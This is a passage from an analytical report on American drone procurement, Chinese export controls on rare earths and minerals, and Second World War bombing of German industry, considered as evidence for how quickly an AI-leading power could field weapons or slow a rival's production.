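He also says that being first helps most when a weapon is expensive and has no commercial market, as with stealth aircraft. Cheap drones do have a commercial market, and launching one doesn't require a model like ChatGPT. Precise mass therefore draws the United States into competition where a technological lead is worth less than usual. Foreign Affairs argued in June 2026 that the country can't count on an advantage in either drones or AI, as it once could in stealth. That seems fair about drones but too pessimistic about AI, where the United States still leads by some months.

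The Pentagon chose precise mass because it worried about being outnumbered by China. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) quotes Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, as wanting to overcome China's "advantage in mass: more ships, more missiles, more forces". Spreading combat power over many cheap machines would make the loss of any one matter less. It would also force China to choose between letting drones through and using expensive interceptors to stop them.

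### What happened to Replicator

On 28 August 2023 Hicks announced the Replicator initiative, a Pentagon plan to field "multiple thousands" of attritable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, which meant by August 2025 at the latest. Attritable systems are cheap enough that commanders can accept losing them.

*Move Fast and Scale*, by Hicks and Aaron Sherman, who was her speechwriter, gives an insider's history of what followed, though neither is a neutral judge. Hicks approved the first group of weapons in December 2023, and troops received the first deliveries in May 2024 or soon after. She approved a second group that summer, with more emphasis on software that would let different drones work together. The Pentagon has confirmed only some of its choices, including two aerial drones from Anduril and the Switchblade 600 from AeroVironment, which circles until its operator finds a target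 and then dives into it.

Replicator was to cost about $1 billion, split roughly equally over two years. This was tiny next to a US defence budget that reached about $1 trillion in 2026, but Congress still made the money hard to spend. It passed the 2024 defence budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025, which left spending largely frozen at the previous year's levels.

The choice of drone mattered as much as the budget. According to Steckler, most of the drones delivered were Switchblades, at roughly $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. A billion dollars would buy 10,000 Switchblades if the Pentagon spent it on nothing else. At that price, the budget could cover "multiple thousands" of drones but could not come close to Ukrainian numbers.

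Officials have described Replicator's results very differently. In January 2025, just before leaving office, Hicks said it was on track. That June, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress that it had made "enormous strides" towards fielding thousands of drones, according to Responsible Statecraft. In August T.S. Allen, who had run Replicator's first phase, said it had delivered "hundreds of drones to warfighters" by the time he left. He called this "mission accomplished", though Aviation Today (2025) reports that when he left, "a couple of months" earlier, thousands more were on contract and still coming off the assembly line.

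These statements are compatible, because a programme can be on track, have thousands of drones on order and have delivered only hundreds. Some of the counts also seem separate but share a source. The Congressional Research Service attributes its figure of "hundreds" to a former official and links to the Brookings Institution (2025) event at which Allen spoke, and Responsible Statecraft cites the Congressional Research Service. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025) says several current and former officials suggested a similar number, but the Pentagon wouldn't confirm it.

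Replicator had probably delivered hundreds of drones by early summer 2025. It may have delivered many more by the end of August, but nobody outside the Pentagon has shown that it reached thousands. The exact number is classified, according to The Washington Times (2025).

Secrecy may also have slowed production. Hicks and Sherman say the Pentagon withheld details to keep them from Chinese intelligence, which frustrated technology firms that needed to show investors a likely return. If investors won't pay for a factory without seeing the orders, hiding a weapon can make the leader take longer to field it.

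Replicator has since passed through several offices. In September 2024 the Pentagon announced a second phase, for defences against small drones, and in August 2025 Hegseth moved that work to a new task force. By November 2025 the attack drones had gone to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, part of Special Operations Command. A former official told The Washington Times that he hoped the group would remember "the hard lessons learned by the Replicator team". A year later the Pentagon was crediting its deliveries to another office, the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems. It was also planning a new command for autonomous warfare by October 2027.

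### Orders and deliveries in 2026

The Pentagon's main effort to buy small attack drones is now the Drone Dominance Program. Its target is more than 200,000 drones by 2027, according to Harper's *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Scholar Says Pentagon Talks With Automakers Expose Structural Strain* (2026) puts the program's budget at $1.1 billion, or about $5,500 a drone. That is far cheaper than the Switchblade, but still several times the Ukrainian price.

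Firms compete in a series of trials called Gauntlets, in which soldiers fly the drones. After the first, early in 2026, the Pentagon ordered about 30,000 drones. After the second, in September, it planned to buy about 60,000 more, which would bring the total to 45% of the target. The third Gauntlet should start about six months after the second, and the fourth about six months after the third ends, so the last orders may not go out until late 2027. A Ukrainian drone maker working with a British partner won the first trial by more than ten points, which suggests that American firms still had a lot to learn.

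One-way attack drones also need explosives, and in June 2026 the Pentagon published a separate list of preferred suppliers for them. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon reveals preferred munitions for one-way attack drones*, says these suppliers were competing to provide cheap payloads that would fit any design. A common payload should help, because a factory could make warheads without knowing which drone the Pentagon would choose. But if the explosives arrive late, the Pentagon will have many drones it can't use as weapons.

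The Army's SkyFoundry partnership with industry has a much larger goal, to "produce and procure millions of drones" within two to three years, according to Steckler. Ukraine shows that a country can reach such numbers, but US purchases so far have not come close.

The best evidence of actual deliveries comes from the Middle East. Simkins (2026), in *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone in Iran strikes*, reports that American forces first used LUCAS, a copy of the Shahed drone, in combat on the first day of the war with Iran. In November the Pentagon announced that it had delivered more than 25,000 unmanned and counter-drone systems to the region during the year, for $782 million. Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026) reports that more than 24,000 of these were defences against drones, about 1,300 were one-way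 attack drones, and just over 100 were unmanned boats and submarines.

The headline figure is therefore a poor measure of America's ability to attack with drones. Iran launched 1,300 drones about every twelve days in the first phase of the war. Still, 1,300 attack drones in less than a year is progress after Replicator's hundreds, and the defensive equipment is useful against a rival that can build millions of drones.

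| Programme | Announced | Ordered or planned | Delivered | Limits in a war over Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator, first phase | Thousands by August 2025 | Thousands on contract by mid-2025 | Hundreds by mid-2025 | Mostly Switchblades, which struggled in Ukraine |
| Drone Dominance | More than 200,000 by 2027 | About 30,000 ordered and 60,000 planned | Unclear | Short range |
| SkyFoundry | Millions in two to three years | Unclear | Unclear | Depends on the types built |
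| Attack drones for the Middle East | – | – | More than 1,300 in 2026 | In the wrong region |

### Asking the carmakers

In late November the Wall Street Journal reported that the Pentagon was talking to General Motors, Ford and the Canadian parts maker Magna about mass-producing parts for drones. *Pentagon eyes automotive giants to expand US military drone production*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, says the three companies would supply drone companies rather than build whole drones. GM was considering making motors. Nobody had signed a deal, and Reuters couldn't verify the report.

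Carmakers would probably help more by making drone parts than by building whole drones. American start-ups can already design and assemble drones, but they lack experience in making components by the hundred thousand. GM has begun making missile parts, and earlier in the year it sent Lockheed Martin housing components for the Patriot.

The carmakers have good reasons to hesitate. According to *Uncle Sam Wants GM And Ford To Build Drones* (Chilton, 2026), they worry about low margins, damage to their reputations from making weapons, and whether the orders will last. The Pentagon estimates that the market for military drones could reach $30 billion, but Drone Dominance is worth about $1.1 billion. Any firm that built a plant to serve a $30 billion market would be taking a big risk.

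Zhang Guoxi, a Chinese scholar, adds that the money may not survive the 2028 presidential election, according to ChinaTechNews's summary of his commentary in the state-affiliated Global Times. He has an interest in making American industry look weak. But the carmakers seem to share the worry about demand, which would explain why they haven't signed.

During the Second World War, American carmakers stopped making cars and built aircraft and tanks instead. The government was their main customer, and they had little else to sell. To build drones today, they would have to take engineers away from electric cars, while competing with Chinese firms, for an order that might be cancelled.

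### What has slowed production?

Factories were only part of the problem with Replicator. In interviews with Steckler, two officials involved in it put much of the blame on bureaucracy. Replicator had no budget line of its own, so its money came through the Army, Navy and Air Force, which insisted on using their existing contracts. A committee of the services chose the aircraft, and some of the officers making purchasing decisions may have lacked the technical knowledge to choose well. One office managed the Switchblade drone as an aircraft while another managed its munition.

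The Pentagon has since put single officials in charge of whole groups of weapons, which should prevent that last problem. But it lost about 8% of its civilian staff in 2025, including some of the people who knew how to manage a purchase.

Industry was weak partly because the Pentagon had bought so little. Clark (2023), a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, said in written testimony to Congress that low orders had discouraged firms from expanding, and that those that had invested in factories had lost money or left the business. In *Characterizing the Uncrewed Systems Industrial Base*, a RAND study published four months before Hicks announced Replicator, Wilson, Pint and colleagues (2023) expected orders to rise until 2026 without straining industry. Their forecast was reasonable for the modest purchases then planned, though it looks badly wrong next to a target of 200,000 drones.

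Wilson and colleagues describe the industry as more fragile than critical, meaning that the country could easily lose some suppliers but would have less trouble replacing them. This is fairly encouraging for a wartime expansion, because new firms could enter the business once someone placed orders. For example, the tiny manufacturer of LUCAS got the drone into combat on a $30 million contract. Steckler cautions that nobody knows how far that firm can scale up.

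Larger drones are harder to mass-produce. Few firms make them, and Wilson and colleagues found that shortages of welders and workers skilled in forging held back production of unmanned boats and submarines. They also recommended finding safer supplies of small-drone motors and lithium-ion batteries, which American firms bought largely from abroad. If GM does make motors, it will fill a gap that RAND pointed out three years earlier.

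American AI companies also compete with drone makers for equipment. Blue Water Autonomy, a start-up that builds unmanned ships, told Steckler that it needs engines from manufacturers such as Caterpillar. AI datacentre builders buy the same engines in bulk for their generators. So the spending that maintains America's lead in AI can make it harder to build the weapons that would exploit that lead, at least until the engine makers expand production.

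American labour is also expensive. A Ukrainian drone company told Steckler that it pays its average worker $500 a month, and a comparable American earns about ten times as much. One manufacturer also told him that building drones in the United States costs "literally 100 times" more because of the ban on Chinese components in weapons. That can't be true of drones in general, because the Pentagon expects to buy 200,000 for about $5,500 each. American drones will still be more expensive than Ukrainian or Chinese ones unless machines do much more of the work.

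Testing involves a harder trade-off between speed and reliability. The Pentagon fielded the Switchblade quickly by its own standards, but early tests had not prepared the drone for the jamming in Ukraine, where it performed poorly. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by nearly three quarters. The cut may speed up deliveries, but it also makes it more likely that some drones will fail when soldiers need them.

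Steckler expects a war with China to remove most of the political and bureaucratic obstacles. But new factories and component suppliers would take time to develop, and the fighting might end before they were ready.

### How far can a cheap drone fly?

All 11 drones that the Pentagon tested for distance in the second Gauntlet flew 15 kilometres, a big improvement on the first Gauntlet, in which only 24% flew 10 kilometres. But 15 kilometres is far too short to cross the Taiwan Strait, let alone to reach Taiwan from the nearest large American bases. The Congressional Research Service also questioned whether Replicator's drones had enough range and could cope with Pacific weather.

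A drone that flies farther needs more fuel or a bigger battery, and a larger airframe to carry it. It also needs a way to find its target once it is out of radio range. All of this costs money. A Shahed costs at least 20 times as much as an ordinary Ukrainian FPV, and it is still slow and useful mainly against stationary targets.

High-end drones include those that can fly with fighters. The Air Force wants 500 of its first type by 2032, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026). They hardly count as precise mass at Bronk's estimated price of $20–30 million each. All 500 would cost $10–15 billion, about ten times the budget for Drone Dominance, and there would be one for every 400 small drones.

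The alternative is to carry short-range drones closer to the fight. American forces have already launched LUCAS from a warship's flight deck. But the ship then has to come within range of Chinese missiles, and the number of drones that can attack depends on how many it can carry and launch rather than on how many a factory can make.

The United States could also store drones in Taiwan before a war. Drones with a range of 15 kilometres could hit troops on a beach and landing craft approaching it. Once China had blockaded the island, though, newly made American drones would have great difficulty getting there, so the stored drones would be weapons for the first few weeks.

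### Do the Americans need as many as the Chinese?

Clark thought in 2023 that Replicator would probably miss its target, and public evidence suggests he was right. But he thought it had a bigger problem than production. China is close to the likely battlefield and can concentrate on American forces, while the United States has commitments around the world. He argued that China could therefore deploy targets more cheaply, and in larger numbers, than the United States could hit them. If America competed only on numbers, it would be "perpetually playing catch-up".

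He wanted the Pentagon to pursue adaptability instead, by taking existing drones, giving them jobs simple enough to do reliably, and combining them with crewed forces in ways China can't predict. For example, he suggested using the Air Force's larger combat drones as jammers before expecting them to find their own way through Chinese defences and bomb targets. AI would help find new combinations and link the machines together.

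This would use America's strength in software, and the second group of Replicator purchases moved in that direction. It would also reduce the number of drones the United States needs, but the military would still need many, because even a clever plan could involve losing 500 of them.

Hicks and Sherman say that Hicks never thought precise mass alone could defeat Chinese aggression. Their aim was to deter China, and for that the United States needs enough weapons to stop an invasion, even if China builds more. China might build millions of drones a year, but taking Taiwan would still depend on getting a limited number of ships across the water.

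Suppose, with invented numbers, that China sends 1,000 landing craft, each takes five hits to disable, and one drone in ten gets through. The defenders would need 50,000 drones, a quarter of the Drone Dominance target. That number doesn't depend on how many drones China builds for its own attacks.

The defenders would need more drones if China used its factories to protect its landing craft. With one convincing decoy for every real craft, they would need 100,000. Without decoys, but with jammers and guns that let only one drone in fifty through, they would need 250,000, more than the whole target. Clark's argument about cheap targets therefore still matters, though it no longer follows that the United States must build one drone for every Chinese drone. Better AI could help the defenders most by telling decoys from landing craft and steering drones through the jamming.

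This reply has limits. A small drone's warhead might wreck a landing craft, but it would do much less damage to a big ferry, so the defenders would still need mines and anti-ship missiles. Heavy fighting would also use up 200,000 drones quickly. Ukraine uses about 9,000 a day, and at that rate the stock would last about three weeks, roughly the length of most of CSIS's war games.

Stopping an invasion doesn't end a blockade. Chinese ships could stay well beyond the range of small drones launched from the beaches, and the United States would need longer-range weapons month after month to drive them off. American production would matter far more in a blockade than in an invasion, but most of the drones the Pentagon is now buying in bulk couldn't reach the ships.

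## Can China choke off the materials and parts that American weapons need?

The Pentagon wants 200,000 small drones, each with electric motors that need strong magnets. China makes nearly all the world's magnets of this kind. So a large manufacturer can stop selling an AI leader the materials and parts its factories need, as well as outbuild it.

### From ore to motor

The magnets contain rare earths, a group of 17 metallic elements that are fairly common in the ground but hard to separate. Getting from a mine to a weapon takes five steps:

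1. A mine crushes the rock and concentrates the minerals that contain rare earths.
2. A refinery separates the elements from one another. They are so alike chemically that this can take hundreds of stages.
3. A metal maker turns the refined oxides into metal and melts it with iron and boron.
4. A magnet maker grinds this alloy to powder, presses it in a magnetic field so that the grains line up, bakes it solid and cuts it to shape.
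5. A motor maker builds the magnets into a motor, which might turn a drone's propeller or move the fins that steer a missile.

China's share of rare earth production rises at each stage from mine to magnet. In 2024 it mined 60% of the rare earths that go into magnets, refined 91% of them and made 94% of the finished magnets, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) summary *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. Hiru News reports a newer IEA estimate that China's share of refining fell to 85% in 2025, after new plants opened in the United States and Malaysia.

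America has more trouble processing rare earths than mining them. Johnston (2026), in *Rare Earths*, a US Geological Survey chapter, estimates that American mines produced 51,000 tonnes in 2025, about 13% of the world total. But in 2022 the country exported most of its ore and made only 95 tonnes of rare-earth compounds and metals. By 2025 it was making 8,900 tonnes, though it still relied on imports for about two thirds of what it used.

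American ore also contains very little of some important elements. Ordinary neodymium magnets weaken when they get hot, as they may in a missile or a fighter, so magnet makers add dysprosium or terbium. These "heavy" rare earths are scarce in the type of ore that California's Mountain Pass mine produces. *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains* (Sanderson, 2026) gives average compositions for that type. On those averages, 51,000 tonnes would contain about 6,000 tonnes of neodymium but only 15 tonnes of dysprosium.

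### What China has restricted

China's controls apply to "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. China has added the controls in stages since 2023, and suspended some after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea in autumn 2025.

| Date | Control | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium exports | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
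| December 2024 | Ban on selling dual-use goods to American military users | In force |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and magnets containing them | In force |
| October 2025 | Licences for five more rare earths, for refining technology and for foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

Both suspensions were due to end in November 2026, and China extended each for two months. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports the extension for the October 2025 rules, and Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports the extension for the minerals ban. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that the April licensing requirements were never suspended.

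These extensions changed little for arms makers. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that China still bans sales to American military users. The ban has been in place for two years, and American firms have kept delivering missiles and drones during that time.

The October rules would be much more restrictive. Sanderson explains that they would require a Chinese licence to trade a product between two other countries if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of its value. That would close many of the indirect routes by which Chinese materials reach American factories, at least on paper.

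### What the controls did to supplies

China's magnet exports fell sharply in April and May 2025 while firms waited for licences. Carmakers in the United States and Europe ran short, and some briefly closed plants. By July, magnet shipments to the United States had returned to their 2024 average. S&P Global, citing customs data, says China's magnet exports for the whole year were 1.3% lower than in 2024, while Sanderson says they rose. Either way, the annual total doesn't show the shortfall, which lasted about three months and would matter more in a war.

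Exports of the oxides that foreign magnet makers need did not recover in the same way. Dysprosium oxide exports fell to zero in May, and exports of the seven controlled elements declined over the year. Sanderson thinks China wants to keep selling finished magnets while controlling the ingredients others need to make their own. Licence applicants also have to tell Beijing who will use the material and what for.

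The December 2024 minerals ban was a more direct test, because it singled out the United States and lasted almost a year. The figures below come from the US Geological Survey's *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026), *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026) and *Antimony* (Klochko, 2026).

| Mineral | Military use | China's share of world output | American imports in 2025 | Average price in 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
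| Gallium | Radar and other electronics | 99% | Metal more than doubled | $439 and $580 per kg |
| Germanium | Infrared lenses | Largest producer, share uncertain | Metal fell 67%, oxide rose 55% | $1,991 and $4,100 per kg |
| Antimony | Ammunition | 36% of mining | Oxide rose 63% | $10 and $25 per pound |

Chinese gallium evidently still reached the United States despite the ban. Outside China, only Japan and Russia still produced new gallium, about nine tonnes a year between them, yet the United States imported 25 tonnes. Some of this may have come from scrap or old stocks, or arrived after China lifted the ban in November, but a good part of it was probably Chinese gallium shipped through other countries.

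Germanium was harder to get. Combined American imports of the metal and its oxide fell by about a quarter, and the metal's price doubled. Antimony became expensive too, but its price peaked in June 2025 and had dropped by a quarter by November. In *Antimony 2026*, the trade publication Fastmarkets described supply as ample.

Fewer shipments would probably get around a wartime ban. In 2025 a trader who resold Chinese gallium to an American firm risked a penalty, but China had good reasons not to pursue every shipment while negotiating over tariffs. In a war, it could stop exports to any country that allowed such resales. It has already put similar pressure on Japan, an American ally. In January 2026, after Japan's prime minister said Japan would help defend Taiwan, China banned dual-use exports to the Japanese military and later to 20 Japanese organisations, including makers of ships and jet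 engines.

### Skydio's batteries

In October 2024 China imposed sanctions on Skydio, the largest American drone maker. The Information's *Startups Gravitate to a New, Pentagon-backed Battery to Bypass China’s Chokehold* describes them as retaliation for American approval of a sale of attack drones to Taiwan. Skydio assembled its drones in the United States and had moved most of its parts supply, but not its batteries, out of China. According to DroneXL (2024), its only battery supplier was a Chinese subsidiary of the Japanese company TDK, and Chinese authorities ordered that supplier to cut all ties with Skydio.

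Skydio told customers that it would ration batteries to one per drone and didn't expect new suppliers until the following spring. It kept delivering drones because it had a large stock to draw on and was already looking for alternatives, but losing one part from one supplier still disrupted it for about half a year. Rationing also hurts reconnaissance crews, who need spare batteries to keep flying, more than users of attack drones, which need only one battery because they are destroyed in the attack.

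Replacing the Chinese battery industry takes longer than replacing one supplier. The Pentagon has awarded Amprius up to $75m to produce drone batteries in the US (Singsit, *Amprius wins up to $75m US DoW grant for drone battery production*, 2026). Global Ordnance and Sparkz aim to start producing them in the US in 2027, more than two years after the sanctions on Skydio (Singsit, *Global Ordnance and Sparkz target US drone battery production in 2027*, 2026).

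In June 2026 China barred sales of dual-use goods to ten more American companies. Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list following US expansion* (2026) lists the drone firms Red Cat and Teal, the motor maker Aveox, USA Rare Earth, and MP Materials, which runs the Mountain Pass mine.

Ukraine's experience is a poor guide to how America would cope without Chinese parts. Ukrainian and Russian drone makers both rely heavily on those parts, and China could sell to both countries because it was not at war with either. An American factory that copied Ukraine's methods would have to find its motors, cameras and batteries elsewhere, at a higher price.

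### Why a small military demand helps

Trade shares measure what a whole economy buys, and weapons use only a little of it. The United States consumed about 19 tonnes of gallium in 2025, and the firms that use it held 3.4 tonnes in stock, about two months' supply for the whole country. If weapons accounted for a tenth of consumption and the government took the entire stock for them, it would last about 21 months, not counting scrap or any military stockpile.

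The same is true of magnets. Forecast International's *Critical Minerals* (2026) reports that the Pentagon invested $400 million in MP Materials and became a part-owner. The Deep Dive's *Pentagon Has Less Than Two Years to Wean Off Chinese Rare Earths* says the company expected to be making 1,000 tonnes of magnets a year by late 2025, compared with China's 300,000 tonnes in 2024. That is very little for carmakers, but drones need far less. If each small drone's motors contain 25 grams of magnet in total, which is a rough guess, all 200,000 drones would need five tonnes, and the 7 million drones that Ukraine planned for 2026 would need 175 tonnes.

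Batteries look manageable by this measure too. If each drone carries 150 watt-hours, 200,000 drones hold about as much energy as the batteries of 400 electric cars. Drones can't simply use car cells, because they need light cells that release energy fast, but the batteries would require very little lithium and graphite.

Even the 15 tonnes of dysprosium in American ore would be enough for a fairly large supply of heat-resistant magnets, 300 tonnes if the magnets are 5% dysprosium. But a refinery would have to recover nearly all of the dysprosium, which makes up 0.03% of the rare earths in the ore.

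### Where it doesn't help

A government that needs gallium for weapons can divert it from phone makers, but this doesn't work for finished parts that no domestic civilian firm makes. Small drone motors are the clearest example. The military would be one of the largest American customers for them, so there is little civilian production to divert. General Motors was only considering making some in late 2026.

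The Pentagon also doesn't know everything it would lose if China cut off supplies. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, reports in *Defense Industrial Base* (2025) that more than 200,000 suppliers contribute to what the Pentagon buys. The main federal purchasing database gives little information about where they make their goods or get their parts. Because a missile needs all its parts, one overlooked magnet three suppliers down the chain could hold up a production line.

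Defense News (2025) quotes the GAO as saying that Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35 fighter, found prohibited Chinese magnets in its supply chain and reported them in 2023 and 2024. The Pentagon then paused manufacturing for several months to look for other suppliers. The magnets worked and China was still selling them, so an American purchasing rule alone caused the delay. The episode gives some idea of how long a cutoff might hold up a complicated weapon even when another source exists.

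A surge in output would also reduce the comfortable margin. Lockheed delivered about 620 Patriot interceptors in 2025, including those for allies. To reach its goal of 2,000 a year, it will need more than three times as much of every material in the missile. Many of the carmakers that might help make weapons also use magnets, and would be short of them too.

### How quickly the gaps could close

Stockpiles bought before a war are the fastest defence, and they are cheap. At 2025 prices, a year of America's gallium consumption would cost about $11 million, roughly the price of four stealthy cruise missiles. The IEA puts the net operating cost of holding a year's exposed imports of magnet materials at around $200 million for all countries outside China combined. Johnston reports that the American government's plan for 2025 allowed it to buy up to 450 tonnes of magnet blocks and 300 tonnes of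 neodymium-praseodymium oxide. Blocks are more useful in an emergency because oxide still has to go through the processing steps that China dominates.

Recycling can help within months where the scrap is easy to find. Tolcin notes that recyclers already recover germanium from lenses in retired military equipment. Recovering rare earths from millions of old cars and wind turbines takes much longer.

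Some materials are easier to replace than others. Lens makers can use special glass instead of germanium in some infrared equipment, but Schnebele says gallium has no effective substitute in many defence electronics. Designers can also use less of a scarce material. After China cut off rare earths to Japan in 2010, Japanese government and industry programmes reduced demand for them by 30%, but too late to help in that crisis. Substitutes also need testing. A distributor told Fastmarkets that safety approval for a substitute flame retardant can take at least six months, and a missile part would probably take longer.

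Allied refineries are a medium-term answer. A Japanese state agency started funding the Australian company Lynas in 2011 and made its first deal with it on heavy rare earths in 2023. Lynas began processing them in Malaysia in 2025. That was two years after the deal, but Lynas already knew how to refine the lighter elements, and fourteen years had passed since the first investment. Britain has a company that makes rare-earth metal and France has a separation plant, so allies could together cover several stages of the supply chain. However, Japan still depends on China for high-purity dysprosium and terbium, despite trying for fifteen years to end that dependence.

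Purchasing bans force suppliers to find other sources before China cuts them off. American law already bans Chinese magnets from weapons, and from January 2027 the ban is due to cover the mining and refining of the materials in them. This gives new producers a guaranteed customer. But if the new plants are late, the Pentagon could create a shortage of its own, as it did with the F-35.

New rare earth and magnet plants outside China may well be late, because China also makes much of the equipment they need. The IEA says very few suppliers outside China make some of the machines that refine rare earths and press magnets, and that buyers can wait several years for them. This makes China's June 2026 sanctions on MP Materials and USA Rare Earth more serious than they look. In *China Hits Back*, Shanghai Metals Market calls the sanctions largely symbolic for magnet exports but expects them to raise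 costs and delay American projects.

The civilian economy will depend on Chinese magnets for at least another decade. The IEA expects existing plants outside China, even with planned expansions, to meet less than a fifth of magnet demand outside China in 2035. But a military can secure its supply long before a car industry can, because it needs hundreds of tonnes of magnets rather than tens of thousands.

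### China's missing chips

China has weak points too, including its supply of rare earths. It gets much of its heavy rare-earth ore from Myanmar, where rebels seized important mines in late 2024. Shipments to China in March 2025 were 89% lower than a year earlier, though trade recovered quickly. Sanderson suggests that China may have imposed the April licences partly to keep scarce material at home, since they came a month after that drop.

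China's dependence on foreign chip technology is more serious. The most advanced AI chips require machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells, and the Dutch government has never let it sell them to China. Most chip-design software is American. In May 2025 Washington restricted sales of that software to China, then lifted the restrictions in July after a trade deal in which China agreed to approve more rare-earth exports.

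These shortages limit how much AI China can run in datacentres to design weapons. They matter much less for drones, which need only a small model and a simple chip that Chinese plants can make with older machines they already own.

Guidance chips for drones would also take little manufacturing capacity. Suppose each drone needs one chip measuring a square centimetre. A standard silicon wafer holds roughly 600 of them, and if a third are faulty, 400 work. A million drones would need 2,500 wafers, which a plant that processes 30,000 a month could make in less than three days. The chips would probably be slower and use more power than the best foreign ones, but that matters little for such a small model.

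A complete embargo could still do gradual damage. Chip plants need spare parts for their foreign machines. They also need light-sensitive chemicals, which come mostly from Japan and don't keep for long. If these supplies ran out, even simple chips might become scarce in the second or third year of a war. Smuggling would ease the shortage, as it has for Russia.

### Which side could replace its inputs first?

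The replacement times below are rough judgments from these cases, and a wartime government might beat some of them.

| Side | Missing input | First relief | Lasting replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Gallium and germanium | At once, from stocks and civilian users | Several years |
| United States | Drone batteries | About six months, from other suppliers | Two to three years |
| United States | Magnets for weapons | Several months, from stocks and allies | Two years or more |
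| China | Simple guidance chips | Already makes them | Needs foreign chemicals and spare parts |
| China | The best AI chips | Smuggling, or more of its weaker chips | Probably longer than any American gap |

The United States could probably replace the materials and parts it lacks sooner than China could replace advanced AI chips, but the shortage would hurt the United States more. Nearly every guided weapon it makes contains magnets, whereas China can build millions of drones without advanced AI chips.

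An embargo on magnets slows American production and lengthens the leader's fielding time, while an embargo on AI chips slows Chinese design and lengthens the rival's response time. In the invented contest between drones and jammers, the leader needed 13 months and the rival 10. If the magnet shortage cut the leader's output by a quarter, the leader would need just over 16 months. If the chip shortage added two months to the rival's design work, the rival would need 12. With both shortages, the leader would be more than four months too late instead of three.

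China's hold over materials would help it most in a war lasting several months to two years, after American stocks had run down and before new plants opened. Stockpiling a year's supply would cover much of that period and cost less than one destroyer. Outsiders can't easily tell how much the United States is buying, because the government didn't release its stockpile plan for 2026.

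## Could the AI leader destroy or disable its rival's factories?

Embargoes take time to deprive factories of supplies. An AI leader with a temporary edge in weapons or hacking might instead attack the rival's industry directly, so that the rival takes longer to respond. It could destroy the plants that make weapons, or the few plants that make some part every weapon needs. It could also cut off electricity or railways, blockade the coast, or hack factory computers to shut them down.

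Heavy damage to a country's factories can cause a much smaller loss of production. The country can move work to any idle machines, repair the damaged plant, split production among smaller sites, or use stocks of parts while repairs go on.

In the invented contest between drones and jammers, the rival starts making jammers at month 8 and has them all by month 10, three months before the leader is ready. If the leader hits the jammer plants at month 8 and halves their output for three months, the rival is ready at month 11.5, still before the leader. Even if output stayed at half indefinitely, the rival would be ready at month 12. A complete halt in jammer production would have to last more than three months for the leader to be ready first.

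### What bombing did to German factories

The largest test of such attacks was the Second World War. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945) examined several hundred German plants, cities and areas, and questioned nearly all the surviving leaders. A second report, on Japan, followed in 1946. (One of the directors was T. P. Wright, of Wright's law.)

In 1943 American bombers attacked the ball-bearing plants around Schweinfurt, which made about half of Germany's supply. After the first raid, in August, output there fell to 35% of its earlier level. The Americans lost 62 of 228 bombers in the second big raid, in October, and did not return for four months. Germany used that time to spread out production, redesign equipment to take other bearings and draw on its stocks. The bombs had wrecked buildings more than machine tools, which made repairs easier. Stocks were nearly gone when output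 began to recover, but the US Strategic Bombing Survey found that the raids had no measurable effect on essential war production.

Aircraft factories recovered even faster. In the last week of February 1944, bombers dropped 3,636 tons on them, yet the German air force accepted more aircraft in March than in January. It accepted 39,807 that year, compared with 15,596 in 1942. The industry had a lot of spare capacity, and a new staff with absolute priority found workers and materials for it. *The Wages of Destruction*, by the economic historian Adam Tooze, shows how brutal this recovery was. Concentration-camp prisoners produced an estimated 35% of the output credited to one Messerschmitt factory, and at least 20,000 people died in just one of the camps that supplied it.

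The extra aircraft did Germany little good. It ran short of fuel and trained pilots, and by May and June 1944 it was losing about half of its fighters every month.

### Would output have risen faster without the bombs?

Rising output doesn't prove that bombing failed. Tooze argues that British raids on the Ruhr, the centre of German coal and steel, halted the growth of arms production in 1943. According to HistoryNet, he describes a shortfall of 400,000 tons of steel a month that caused parts shortages throughout the arms industry. The Survey had estimated that Ruhr steel output fell by only about 10%. Tooze criticises the Survey for relying on Karl Otto Saur, an official with an interest in promoting his own achievements, although the Survey's steel figure came from production records.

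By Tooze's figures, German arms output made no sustained progress from July 1943 to February 1944, when it stood at 230 on an index, and then rose to 330 by July 1944. Output had grown 5.5% a month before the raids, according to HistoryNet, and the armaments minister, Albert Speer, expected to maintain that rate for at least another year. At that rate, the index would have passed 330 in February, so the pause delayed output by roughly five months. Bombing may not explain the whole pause, but even part of that delay would help an AI leader whose advantage is measured in months.

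Attacks on industry also force the defender to devote resources to protecting it. The historian Phillips Payson O'Brien calculates that Germany came to use 60% of its weapons production for aircraft and anti-aircraft munitions, according to Alexander's review of his book *How the War Was Won*, which has the same title. O'Brien argues that air and sea power destroyed over half of Axis equipment before it reached the front. Alexander finds this persuasive but one-sided, because it neglects the land war. For example, American bombers could reach Japan only after troops had captured the Mariana Islands.

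### Oil, railways and electricity

The later campaigns against oil and transport did much more damage to the German war effort, largely because the bombers kept coming back. The figures below are from the Survey.

| Target | Before | Low point | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schweinfurt ball bearings | Normal output | 35% of normal, September 1943 | Complete by autumn 1944 |
| Me 109 fighters | 725 in July 1943 | 357 in December 1943 | Total fighter output peaked in September 1944 |
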